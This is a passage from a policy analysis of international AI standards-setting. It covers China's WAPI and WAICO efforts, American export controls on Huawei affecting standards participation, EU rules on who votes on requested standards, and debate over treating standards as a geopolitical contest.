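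Companies also risk paying for the wrong certificate. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, report that firms don't know which AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules. Small exporters would probably benefit more, since each additional certificate costs them a larger share of their revenue.

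Governments can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid by buying only products that meet it. Faveri and colleagues list purchasing requirements among the financial tools governments use to steer companies, and note that several American states have introduced them for AI. If a health ministry buys only certified chatbots, a company that wants its business must get the certificate, even if no law requires it. This favours countries with large budgets, because a supplier will redesign its product for a big customer before it does so for a small one. A country with a large market can also try to impose its own standard by law, as China did with its wireless security standard, WAPI. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, warned that governments can misuse technical standards to raise trade barriers, although standards can also lower them.

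Patents are a further risk. If nobody can follow a standard without using a patented invention, the patent is "standard-essential" and its owner can charge everyone who complies. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, warn that large companies with lobbying power could make more of their patents standard-essential, and that other firms would then pay higher royalties. Their example is the chip designer Qualcomm, which they say earns more than 75% of its pre-tax profits from licensing.

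This danger is still modest for AI safety. A standard that requires managers to record risks doesn't depend on anyone's invention, though one that specified a particular technique for marking AI-generated images might. A country with experts in the working group is more likely to notice such a requirement before the standard is adopted.

### What the studies measure

Standards bodies and governments often cite large national benefits from standards, and Canayaz and Wang collect several examples. The French standards association attributes nearly a quarter of France's economic growth to standards. A British ministry credited growth in standards with about 13% of labour productivity growth between 1948 and 2002, and a Canadian estimate for 1981 to 2004 was 17%. Canayaz and Wang don't describe how the original studies reached these figures, and the French one comes from an organisation that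 makes standards. As Canayaz and Wang report them, none of the figures separates the benefit of writing a standard from that of using one, so they can't show what a country loses by staying out of the drafting.

Canayaz and Wang's own study comes closer, and they describe it as the first investigation of how AI standards affect companies. They gathered AI standards from committees that an American government plan had identified as important. They then had to deal with the possibility that countries produce more standards because their AI companies are strong, in which case a simple comparison would mistake the cause for the effect.

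Canayaz and Wang's solution uses the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members and others that rotate. Earlier research found that rotating members receive more aid from permanent members while on the Council, perhaps in return for favours. Canayaz and Wang argue that similar favours affect standards committees. The number of AI standards in committees whose secretariat belongs to a permanent member changes when countries rotate on and off the Council. They first estimate these changes, then measure how companies' investment responds.

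The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely a figure normally varies. A rise of one standard deviation in AI standards from American-run committees increased research spending at the average American firm by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with firms in other countries that run secretariats. Investment in buildings and equipment rose by 0.08 compared with the same group and by 0.15 compared with firms from the remaining countries. For committees led by Britain and France, the gains over non-participating countries were 0.14 for buildings and equipment and 0.29 for research.

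The last comparison is the most relevant to exclusion because it compares firms whose countries lead the work with firms whose countries take no part. It is consistent with the game, in which the writer gains more than the follower. However, it measures only the difference between the two groups, so the outsiders may have lost investment or may have gained a little, but less than the leaders.

There is also reason to doubt the method, which works only if Security Council rotation affects companies through standards alone. A country that receives more American aid may also buy more American goods or sign a trade deal, which might lead American firms to invest more. Some of the measured effect could therefore have nothing to do with standards. The study is a working paper, and its exact figures are not reliable enough to base a national budget on.

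Canayaz and Wang's paper offers even less guidance on safety. They include AI safety among their categories of standards, but the effects they highlight are for other subjects. Standards on machine learning were associated with more spending on buildings and equipment, and standards on data exchange with more research. But a one-standard-deviation rise in privacy standards reduced research spending by 0.61 standard deviations, the largest effect they highlight.

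If safety standards work like privacy standards, a country might lose some investment by adopting them, even if it wrote them itself. That loss wouldn't make the standards a mistake. The study counts investment, patents and company value, so a research project that a firm abandoned because it was dangerous would appear only as a loss. Measuring the benefit would require comparing incidents or harm before and after a standard came into use, and most countries still lack consistent incident reporting.

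## Why does China both join existing bodies and build its own?

A country that doesn't want to follow someone else's standard can use its market to impose its own, or try to win the vote in an international committee. China tried both in the early 2000s with WAPI, its standard for securing wireless networks, and failed both times. It has since become one of the most active members of ISO, and in July 2026 it also signed an agreement with 28 other states to create an intergovernmental organisation for AI. Chinese officials justify the new organisation mainly by saying that a few countries are keeping AI and its rules to themselves. But China may also be using standards to build up its own industries, or to gain influence over other governments.

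### The wireless standard that lost

In 2003, China made WAPI its national standard for wireless security. It had a technical reason, because researchers had shown that Wi-Fi's built-in security was easy to break, and IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standard, hadn't finished the replacement. But China also planned to ban wireless equipment that didn't use WAPI. The encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with one of a few Chinese companies that the government had chosen. The manufacturers feared that they would have to hand over their own designs. After the American government objected, China postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2004.

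China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC under the fast-track procedure for finished documents. IEEE's replacement went through the same procedure at the same time, so national bodies were considering two competing solutions. In March 2006 they approved the IEEE text and rejected WAPI, which fell far short of the required two-thirds majority. China had published WAPI's encryption method only two months earlier. The Chinese side accused IEEE of unfair lobbying and appealed, but ISO and IEC let the result stand.

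The usual lesson drawn in China was that technical merit counts for little without allies and experienced people in the committees. The vote also supports a less comfortable lesson, that other countries won't endorse a security method they have had little time to examine, especially if its sponsor has just tried to impose it by law. Both lessons favored arriving early with many experts and writing the first draft. China still made some use of its market, however, and from 2009 it allowed phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI.

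### How China organises AI standards

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is both a government agency and China's voting member in ISO and IEC. Its committees copy the international structure. TC28, the national committee for information technology, corresponds to JTC 1, and one of TC28's subcommittees corresponds to SC 42. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. The European Commission, the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association and Europe's three standards organisations fund the SESEC project to keep a European standards expert in China, partly to promote European standards there. SESEC is therefore not neutral, but it has observed meetings that few other outsiders see.

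A state institute, CESI, runs the secretariat of the Chinese AI subcommittee. More than 400 people from government, companies and universities attended the subcommittee's meetings in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). By then China had published or planned 344 AI standards, up from 280 about half a year earlier and more than three times as many as the international committee, SC 42, had published or under way in September 2025. The government had asked for at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones.

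Companies do much of the drafting. Huawei, which has been under American trade restrictions since 2019, and Alibaba Cloud are among the leaders of a standard that grades how well firms use AI. Ministries also follow the work closely. In April 2026 CESI invited more than 30 senior people to Beijing, most of them from companies and research institutes, and officials from three government departments attended. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) says they discussed Chinese AI companies' struggle to adapt to the rules they meet abroad. Huawei reported on SC 42, a state research academy on ITU, and Alibaba on the body that writes internet protocols. A British mirror committee also brings companies together to agree on a position, but it would be unusual for one company to brief three ministries on an ISO committee's progress.

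China's work on generative AI standards shows how its domestic and international efforts are linked. China leads an SC 42 project to write guidance on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025, the Chinese subcommittee discussed a national standard on the same subject, whose main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text. They planned to borrow the international text's framework but change the technical content so much that the national standard wouldn't count as an adoption. SESEC reports that many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard first, to get early rules in place and gain a first-mover advantage.

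So China is leading work on an international standard that it doesn't intend to adopt at home. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Chinese law places its own demands on generative AI, and Europe also writes its own standards when it finds ISO's inadequate. The national text could still affect foreign companies. China's first national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk, published in October 2025, is voluntary, but CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, finance and other sectors, and SESEC expects large Chinese customers to start asking their suppliers for them. If China made such a standard mandatory for products, the WTO rule on using international standards would apply, and other countries could ask why it had departed from ISO's text.

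A European company that already manages AI risk under ISO/IEC 23894 should find some of the Chinese standard familiar, because it draws on the same document, but the company will find it harder to influence the next one. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in writing the first two parts of China's new standard for large AI models, which cover general requirements and testing. Other foreign firms may have chosen not to take part, but their absence resembles the problem Chinese officials raise when they complain about closed groups abroad.

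### Do the numbers amount to control?

The table compares China's part in SC 42, as SESEC gave it in December 2025, with the committee's totals from September 2025.

| | China | SC 42 as a whole | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered experts | More than 100 | More than 800 | About an eighth |
| Published documents led | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Current projects led | 5 | 61 | 8% |
| Officers | 1 or 3 | 19 | 5% or 16% |

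The last row is uncertain because SC 42's business plan lists one Chinese convenor, whereas SESEC counts two convenors and a group secretary. China may have gained posts in the autumn of 2025, or SESEC may have made a mistake. Even three posts would be fewer than Ireland's four. However, several of China's projects concern safety, including the guidance on generative AI and a published specification, led by Chinese experts, on the controllability of automated AI systems. China's share of the safety work may therefore be larger than its share of the whole programme.

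In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) agree that China's presence in the standards bodies has grown, but they dispute the alarmed view, held by many in Washington, that China is taking the bodies over and manipulating their work in a bid for technological domination. China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005, the year before the WAPI vote, and in 668 in 2021, when only Britain and Germany took part in more. But it ran 69 secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth.

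Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that a count of seats or proposals overstates influence for two reasons. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international body, which encourages weak proposals that committees quickly reject. And a country pushing a bad standard has to get it past the other members and then persuade companies to use it, when the industry can usually ignore it.

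Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for evidence of manipulation in comments that 15 American organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise treat this finding as tentative, partly because companies with business in China may prefer to keep quiet. Some cases certainly exist. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had been told, against the rules, to vote for Huawei's proposal.

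In SC 42, the figures fit Sheehan and Feldgoise's account better than the more alarmed one. China has an eighth of the experts and 8% of the current projects, and every national body has one vote, so China doesn't control the committee. The strongest safeguard Sheehan and Feldgoise describe is that industry can ignore a bad standard, but this safeguard is weaker where a law such as the EU's AI Act relies on the standard. They also point out that the Chinese government gives its companies the money and people to write strong early drafts. That is legitimate influence, which other governments could match by paying their own experts.

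### The official case

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for dialogue between national standards authorities and relies on ITU, ISO and IEC to speed up work on standards for safety, industry and ethics. It doesn't propose replacing the existing standards bodies. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang said that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed to coordinate their policies and standards, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*.

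In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had already opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. SESEC lists the initiative among the four policy documents that guide Chinese AI standards, so engineers are supposed to take notice of it too.

President Xi Jinping repeated the argument in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. According to The Indian Express, he said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance, and that countries should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He also objected to placing one country's security above that of others. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that Xi called for more awareness of AI's risks and for humans to keep control of it, and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars.

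Xi's argument is easy to follow. Any government can call a technology a security matter, and no other government can check the claim. If a few countries restrict AI on those grounds and also write the rules for using it safely, the rest have to accept both the restrictions and the rules, even if the concern about safety is sincere. A body that any country may join would at least let them help write the rules.

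Recent events have made this more persuasive. China wasn't among the founding members of the safety institutes' international network. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two new models after the American government told it to suspend access for foreigners, and The Indian Express gives this as a reason for the fear that safety could become a pretext for denying technology to others. But Xi's position doesn't specify which restrictions would be justified, so it is of little use as a rule against overstretching national security. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, a government that limited access to it wouldn't be stretching the idea of national security at all.

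### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Fudan University reports that Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that November, hoping it would lead to cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Guterres told the conference the next day that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO itself is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026).

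The agreement commits WAICO to international cooperation and to the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Six members of the RCC, an organisation of post-Soviet communications authorities, signed it. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists more specific functions, including harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk.ru mentions joint research and education, exchanging technology and aligning national strategies.

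These are tasks for a forum or a development agency, and none of these accounts describes a power to bind members, inspect a laboratory or test a model. "Harmonising" standards could mean that WAICO writes its own or that it encourages members to use ISO's. If WAICO does let any country join and follows the WTO committee's other principles, it could reasonably claim to write international standards itself.

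Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how a country can push its domestic standard through an international body with weak procedures, then require everyone in its own market to follow the "international" text. They had ITU in mind. China could use WAICO in the same way, though there is no sign so far that it plans to. The risk would depend on how carefully WAICO's members examined a Chinese draft, and most of them have few AI experts.

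Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement after the ceremony, on 30 and 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and by then there were 38 signatories. Russia's government accepted it the same month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect, so it may have confused the two.

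An Iranian newspaper, the Tehran Times, has since reported a first WAICO summit in Beijing. In its article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iranian officials say that some other members liked the proposal. The article wrongly lists Iran among the original 29 signatories, so it may also be overstating the meeting by calling it a summit. If the account is broadly right, the members are still discussing which departments WAICO should have.

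### Who joined, and who didn't

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, but they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No EU country is on the list, nor are the United States, Britain, Japan or South Korea. China is the only member with a leading AI industry.

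Brazil signed and India did not, although both are large democracies in the BRICS group with China. India's rivalry with China is a likelier reason than lack of influence over standards, which can't explain the difference because neither Brazil nor India holds any of SC 42's 19 posts. India also hosted its own global AI summit in New Delhi, so it has less need for a Chinese platform. South Africa, one of the few developing countries with an SC 42 post, joined WAICO anyway.

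Joining WAICO also doesn't mean rejecting Western-led groups. Kenya belongs to WAICO and was also one of the ten initial members of the safety institutes' network, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Joining both requires almost nothing from a government with few experts and little money, and it keeps two sources of help open. The list of members therefore shows that many countries want what China is offering, but not that they share its views on safety or would use a Chinese standard when a European customer wanted a different one.

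WAICO could still affect enquiry ballots in ISO and IEC. If all 38 signatories had a vote and opposed the same draft, each with technical reasons, at least 114 other countries would have to vote in favour to keep the share of votes against to a quarter. That would be very difficult, so a united WAICO could block almost anything. Passing its own text would be harder, since developing countries make up only about a third of SC 42's national bodies. But 38 governments with such different interests would rarely agree on the details of an AI standard, and some of them may not have a full vote.

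### Exclusion, industry or influence?

If exclusion were the main cause of China's behaviour, China would rely on common bodies where it has a seat and build its own where others have shut it out. The timing offers some support, because China proposed WAICO eight months after the safety institutes' network met without it. But that network develops ways to test advanced models, and public accounts of WAICO don't suggest that it will do the same. If China had mainly wanted to make up for being left out of a testing network, it would probably have founded a rival network.

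SC 42 is a better test because China isn't excluded there. It has a vote, holds posts, runs its own projects and leads the work on generative AI risks. Chinese experts still want a separate national standard on that subject, preferably before the international one is ready. Industrial policy explains this and exclusion doesn't, because an early national standard gives Chinese companies rules that suit their products and a head start in meeting them. SESEC reaches the same conclusion about the system as a whole. The Chinese subcommittee's 2026 plan even gives more opportunities for Chinese products as a reason for working with foreign standards bodies.

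American restrictions also give China, which can't buy advanced chips, a strong reason to develop its own and then write standards for them. A CESI official told the December 2025 meeting that China was moving from dependence on foreign chips, models and test methods to a "closed-loop" system that supplies everything at home. Being denied technology is thus one cause of the industrial policy, but this grievance is separate from being left out of standards committees, and another seat in SC 42 wouldn't resolve it.

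Industrial policy is a less convincing explanation of WAICO. China may hope to sell more AI in Indonesia or Brazil, and Chatham House notes that cheap, capable Chinese models support China's diplomacy. But Lesotho and Dominica will never be important customers, though each has a vote in the UN General Assembly, as Germany does. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, suggests that WAICO may be more useful to China as a network of partners and a source of support for its positions at the UN than as a way of shaping the rules directly. China's own account fits this view. The Chinese news site Yicai (2026) reports that when China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South.

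There is also a precedent in international finance, where China helped found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the BRICS bank but stayed in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The Indian Express describes the new banks as attempts to break Western dominance of the field, with limited success. A rising power gains from belonging to both kinds of institution, because the old ones still make most of the decisions and the new ones give it an alternative if it loses there.

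The evidence therefore favours industrial policy as the main reason for China's work on standards, and influence as the main reason for WAICO. Exclusion explains more about how China presents WAICO and why it appeals to other countries. This judgement could change once WAICO produces technical documents. If it mostly trains officials and helps its members take part in SC 42, developing countries would benefit without any harm to the existing system. If it publishes test methods that only Chinese laboratories can carry out, and its members require those tests when buying AI systems, the industrial explanation would apply to WAICO as well.

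## Why do the United States and Europe fear losing control of standards?

The United States and Europe have a position to lose because they built most of the standards system that other countries now find hard to influence. They worry that other members will outvote them, and that China will write the rules in places where they are absent. The second worry is better founded. The best evidence for it is a mistake the American government made in 2019, when its attempt to isolate a Chinese company also kept American engineers from contributing to standards discussions.

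Europe has less reason than the United States to fear a vote in ISO. For almost two decades after its founding in 1947, ISO was largely a western European project, and its rule of one vote per country still suits Europe. In a ballot of 75 national bodies, 19 of the EU's 27 could block a draft alone. The United States has one vote, the same as Malta, and relies for influence on its companies, its engineers and the posts they hold.

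Those companies mostly act without government direction. In 1978, when large firms were using standards-writing to lock out competitors, the Federal Trade Commission concluded that the government should regulate it. Instead, a 1982 circular, since revised, tells federal agencies to use privately written standards unless that would be impractical or unlawful. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes the government as usually a convenor and participant, led by NIST. This arrangement works well when American firms take part, but it leaves Washington with few other ways to influence standards when they don't.

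### How a ban on Huawei silenced American engineers

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on its Entity List. Anyone who exports American goods or technology, including technical information, to a listed company needs a licence. An American engineer who explained a design to a committee with a Huawei delegate present might therefore have broken the law.

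Six days later, the department issued a temporary licence that let American firms work on 5G standards alongside Huawei in recognised standards bodies. Many firms still avoided Huawei. By June, Intel, Qualcomm, the research firm InterDigital and the South Korean operator LG Uplus had told employees not to discuss technical standards with Huawei's engineers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Softpedia's *US tech firms forbid employees to get in touch with Huawei* (2019).

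Huawei continued to attend committee meetings. Reuters' *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule* cites industry and government officials who said that American engineers sat in silence while Huawei gained a stronger voice. Because committees settle most of a standard's text by discussion, a silent expert has little influence even if their country keeps its vote.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, needed three rules and more than five years to undo the damage.

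| Rule | Listed organisations it covered | What Americans could share without a licence | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology, to write or revise a standard in a consensus body | Every other listed organisation |
| September 2022 | Those listed under the main provision | The same, plus low-level software and some encryption technology, if the authors meant to publish the standard | More than 400 organisations listed under other provisions |
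| July 2024 | All of them | The same items, including for work on standards already published | Advanced technology, and standards that nobody intends to publish |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies share low-level technology with Huawei for standards work but kept the ban on sharing it for commercial purposes. "Low-level" here means technology that the American control list either omits or includes only for anti-terrorism reasons. Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage in Tech* that the United States would not "cede leadership in global innovation". ANSI, the American national standards body, welcomed the change, and Huawei said it wanted to continue the discussions.

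Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who advises standards organisations, called the 2020 rule a big improvement but said it wouldn't help American companies in every case, according to IEEE ComSoc's *U.S. Commerce Dept NO-OP rule allows U.S. companies to work with Huawei*. The rule fell short because Huawei was one of many listed organisations, and a company lawyer who had cleared a meeting with Huawei still had to worry about the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international bodies for this reason. Standards bodies also began to regard the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

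The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) widened the exception, but the government was adding organisations to the list under other provisions faster than the exception could cover them. Six commenters said the controls were still holding back American participation. One expected its legal department to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed organisation might appear. Another pointed out that standards bodies would have to separate their standards work from their other work and monitor what members said to each other.

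The most worrying comment for safety was about security flaws. Large Chinese companies find weaknesses in widely used hardware and software. The commenter argued that if the rules shut these companies out, they might write their own standards and keep those discoveries to themselves. The same could happen with AI, where a Chinese laboratory may be the first to notice that a common safeguard fails.

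In 2024 the Bureau stopped making exceptions for particular organisations and instead removed qualifying standards work from the export rules. It concluded that the danger of losing American participation "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology in standards meetings.

The Bureau was responding to only nine relevant comments, from organisations that wanted looser rules, and it gave no count of American proposals before and after 2019. These documents therefore don't show how much influence American firms lost. But firms had no obvious reason to fake their silence, since it gave a competitor an advantage. The government also came to agree with the complaint, though it had imposed the restrictions and would have preferred a different conclusion.

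Huawei follows SC 42 closely enough to brief Chinese ministries on it, so American AI experts face the same question as the 5G engineers did. The 2024 rule resolves this for ordinary committee work, because SC 42 publishes its standards, but it is less helpful for the most sensitive safety tests. Suppose American and Chinese developers wanted to compare questions that reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They would want to keep the questions secret, because the questions are hazardous and a developer could train its model to pass. That exchange wouldn't meet the condition on publication, so the American side would probably need a licence to include a listed Chinese organisation. The caution is sensible, but it restricts work on the tests that frontier safety most lacks.

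### What does Washington want now?

In the 2024 rule, the American government's main worry was that its companies would not take part in writing standards. Since 2025 it has worried at least as much that international bodies will adopt rules that hold those companies back.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that many international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the ITU, have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan tells the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values, and to counter authoritarian influence.

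A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's new tasks included defending American technology against unnecessary foreign regulation and working with the rest of NIST towards American "dominance" of international AI standards. In February 2026 it began an initiative on AI agents to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. This work could be useful because SC 42 was still planning to identify possible projects on agents.

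Washington views the UN much less favourably. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) found Washington still wary of multilateral forums in May 2026, although they thought its preference for light regulation might be changing after Anthropic announced a model that could exploit unknown security flaws on a large scale. In September 2026, President Trump was still warning that efforts to regulate AI would help China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

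The United States wants to lead in technical committees and to keep political bodies away from AI. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because a committee can define a robustness test without settling who should govern the technology. But it doesn't work for ITU, a UN agency that also writes technical standards. If American officials treat ITU as a political body and stay away, they leave its AI standards to the governments that attend.

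Announcing "dominance" as an aim is also awkward in a system that depends on consent. ANSI will soon need other countries' votes for the next chair of SC 42, and those countries could be less willing to support its candidate if they believe Washington wants the post in order to control the committee.

The poor attendance of leading developers, which Roberts and Ziosi reported, is a more basic obstacle to American leadership. No export rule keeps OpenAI out of SC 42. American developers have mostly preferred their own safety frameworks, and the US government has few ways to change that.

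### Europe's quarrel with its own standards body

Europe has many votes in ISO but few of the leading AI companies. The European Commission's fear is therefore mostly about who writes European standards.

In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission tied Europe's competitiveness, technological independence and values to the success of European experts in standards bodies. It complained that other countries were giving their industries an advantage through assertive standards policies. It also criticised ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, for allowing "an uneven voting power to certain corporate interests". Many of ETSI's largest members are American or Asian. When the Commission asked ETSI for a standard to support a European law, foreign companies could help decide whether ETSI accepted the request and what the standard required.

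Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, changed this. It covers only the standards that the Commission requests, and it reserves three decisions for national standards bodies from the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein:

- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
- whether to start the new projects that the request needs
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

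Other members can still advise, and their engineers can still draft. By Kerry's figures, the Commission initiates only about 20% of European standards, so foreign companies keep their votes on most of ETSI's work. But the standards it requests usually support a law, which makes them the hardest for foreign companies to ignore.

Non-European firms have a good objection. An American chip designer could pay its ETSI fees and send its best engineers for 15 years, write most of a standard, and still have no vote on its adoption. It would then have to follow the standard or prove that another method is as good. This seems inconsistent with the WTO principle that standards bodies should be open and impartial, which European officials also endorse.

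The case for the regulation is that these standards help to carry out European laws. A company in California doesn't vote on those laws, and there is no obvious reason it should vote on the details of carrying them out. Companies have no vote in ISO either, where national bodies make the decisions. On balance, the regulation seems defensible, provided that foreign engineers can still argue about the text of the standards.

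The regulation probably restricts large foreign companies less than it appears to, because those with offices in several European countries can place experts on the national committee in each. A company from Nairobi with no European office cannot do this, so a rule meant to limit the power of large foreign companies may restrict small ones most.

For the AI Act, the Commission went further and avoided the problem by leaving ETSI out of AI standard-setting, according to a December 2022 Euractiv report cited by Hennessy and Mügge. It gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies vote. Under the Act, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, although Kerry notes that the final law gave it a narrower power than it had proposed.

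Hennessy and Mügge explain that the Commission has strong reasons to delegate the details of standards because it lacks the technical knowledge to write them, but needs to keep some control because those details are politically charged. How much control it has depends partly on where a standards body gets its authority. European law gives CEN and CENELEC a formal role, which it can also withdraw. ISO doesn't depend on the Commission for its existence, so the Commission has to rely on persuasion there.

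The need for control and speed has begun to damage the standards process. In September 2025 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the development of the EU's AI standards. Three weeks later, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional steps to speed up the standards, which were late. The news service MLex reported that the pause in their usual consensus process was having international repercussions. European standards carry weight abroad partly because many national bodies have debated them, and each shortcut reduces that debate.

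### Europe keeps talking to China

In July 2026 the chair of the European AI standards committee, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference opened the day after the World AI Cooperation Organization held its founding ceremony there.

According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), Hallensleben told the audience that European work was moving beyond risk and compliance towards measurable quality and testing methods. His committee also talked to CESI and the Chinese counterpart of SC 42 about each other's rules and possible cooperation on governance and testing. CEN-CENELEC has an interest in making the visit sound productive, and its account mentions no agreement or joint project. But the two sides now know more about each other's plans, which is of some use to a European manufacturer that must meet Chinese standards in a year or two.

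Europe's approach avoids the worst mistake of the Huawei case, in which the Entity List restricted what engineers could tell each other. Regulation 2022/2480 restricts who may vote on certain standards, so a Chinese expert without a vote on a European standard can still point out that a test doesn't work, and the Europeans can fix it.

### Should governments treat standards as a contest?

Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to compete with China in the political bodies as well as the technical ones. They argue that a country that sets standards can secure its technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download are spreading quickly, and Wong and Fedasiuk think these could entrench Chinese standards, which would help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American firms. They accept that China's diplomacy may have been more performance than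 substance so far, but they think it still earns China goodwill, especially in developing countries, and that the United States loses by staying away.

The most concrete evidence for this fear is the content of Chinese rules. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, has published a safety benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If a health ministry in a third country adopted this benchmark for its purchasing, an American chatbot that gives excellent medical advice could fail because of what it said about Taiwan. Its developer would have to change the answer or lose the contract, and other customers might get the changed answer too.

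However, the spread of Chinese models doesn't force ministries outside China to adopt that benchmark. A hospital in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model today can switch to an American one next year. Chinese tests would be more likely to spread through training courses, purchasing advice and diplomatic agreements. That weakens Wong and Fedasiuk's point about downloads but strengthens their case for attending the meetings where governments discuss these matters.

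The best reply is that governments damage a system both sides depend on when they treat standards as a contest. ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, warned in a paper on 5G that when governments pick strategic priorities for standards, they risk locking in poor ones, encouraging unfair tactics and splitting global standards into national ones. Kerry also worries that government involvement can undermine a process that works because researchers and companies lead it and can adapt quickly.

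This could happen in AI if the United States persuaded its allies to oppose any Chinese draft on incident reporting. Chinese delegates would then have no reason to improve the draft in response to criticism, because better wording wouldn't win any votes. They might take it to their own organisation instead. Companies would then have to report the same accident in two formats, and researchers would struggle to compare the records. The United States and China would both know less about how AI systems fail.

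Some of the enthusiasm for a contest also comes from companies that benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology firms have used the idea of a race with China to seek government contracts and lighter regulation, though it acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe in the race. The article isn't about standards, but it gives a reason to ask for evidence when an industry says that a Chinese proposal threatens the country.

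Kerry and ITIF's position has a weakness on safety. Kerry says the main test of a standard's quality is whether the market adopts it. That test works for Wi-Fi, but companies may ignore a good safety standard because it mostly protects outsiders. Governments therefore have more reason to get involved in safety standards than in most others.

They can do so without telling delegates how to vote. Wong and Fedasiuk are right that the United States should attend, and the Huawei case supports them, since American influence fell when American engineers stopped talking. ITIF suggests removing barriers to participation and letting companies count spending on global standards towards the American tax credit for research. The credit would help Qualcomm, but university laboratories that pay no tax would need grants instead, and some of the people who know most about testing AI models work in those laboratories.

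## What do countries without frontier laboratories want, and does a seat give it to them?

Most countries have no leading AI developer to protect and few people in the standards committees, but their governments have begun to talk about AI often. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some of these governments wanted a say in the rules, others wanted computing power, and Argentina wanted as little regulation as possible. A seat on a standards committee can help a country influence the rules if it has people to fill it, but it doesn't provide computing power.

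### What six governments asked for

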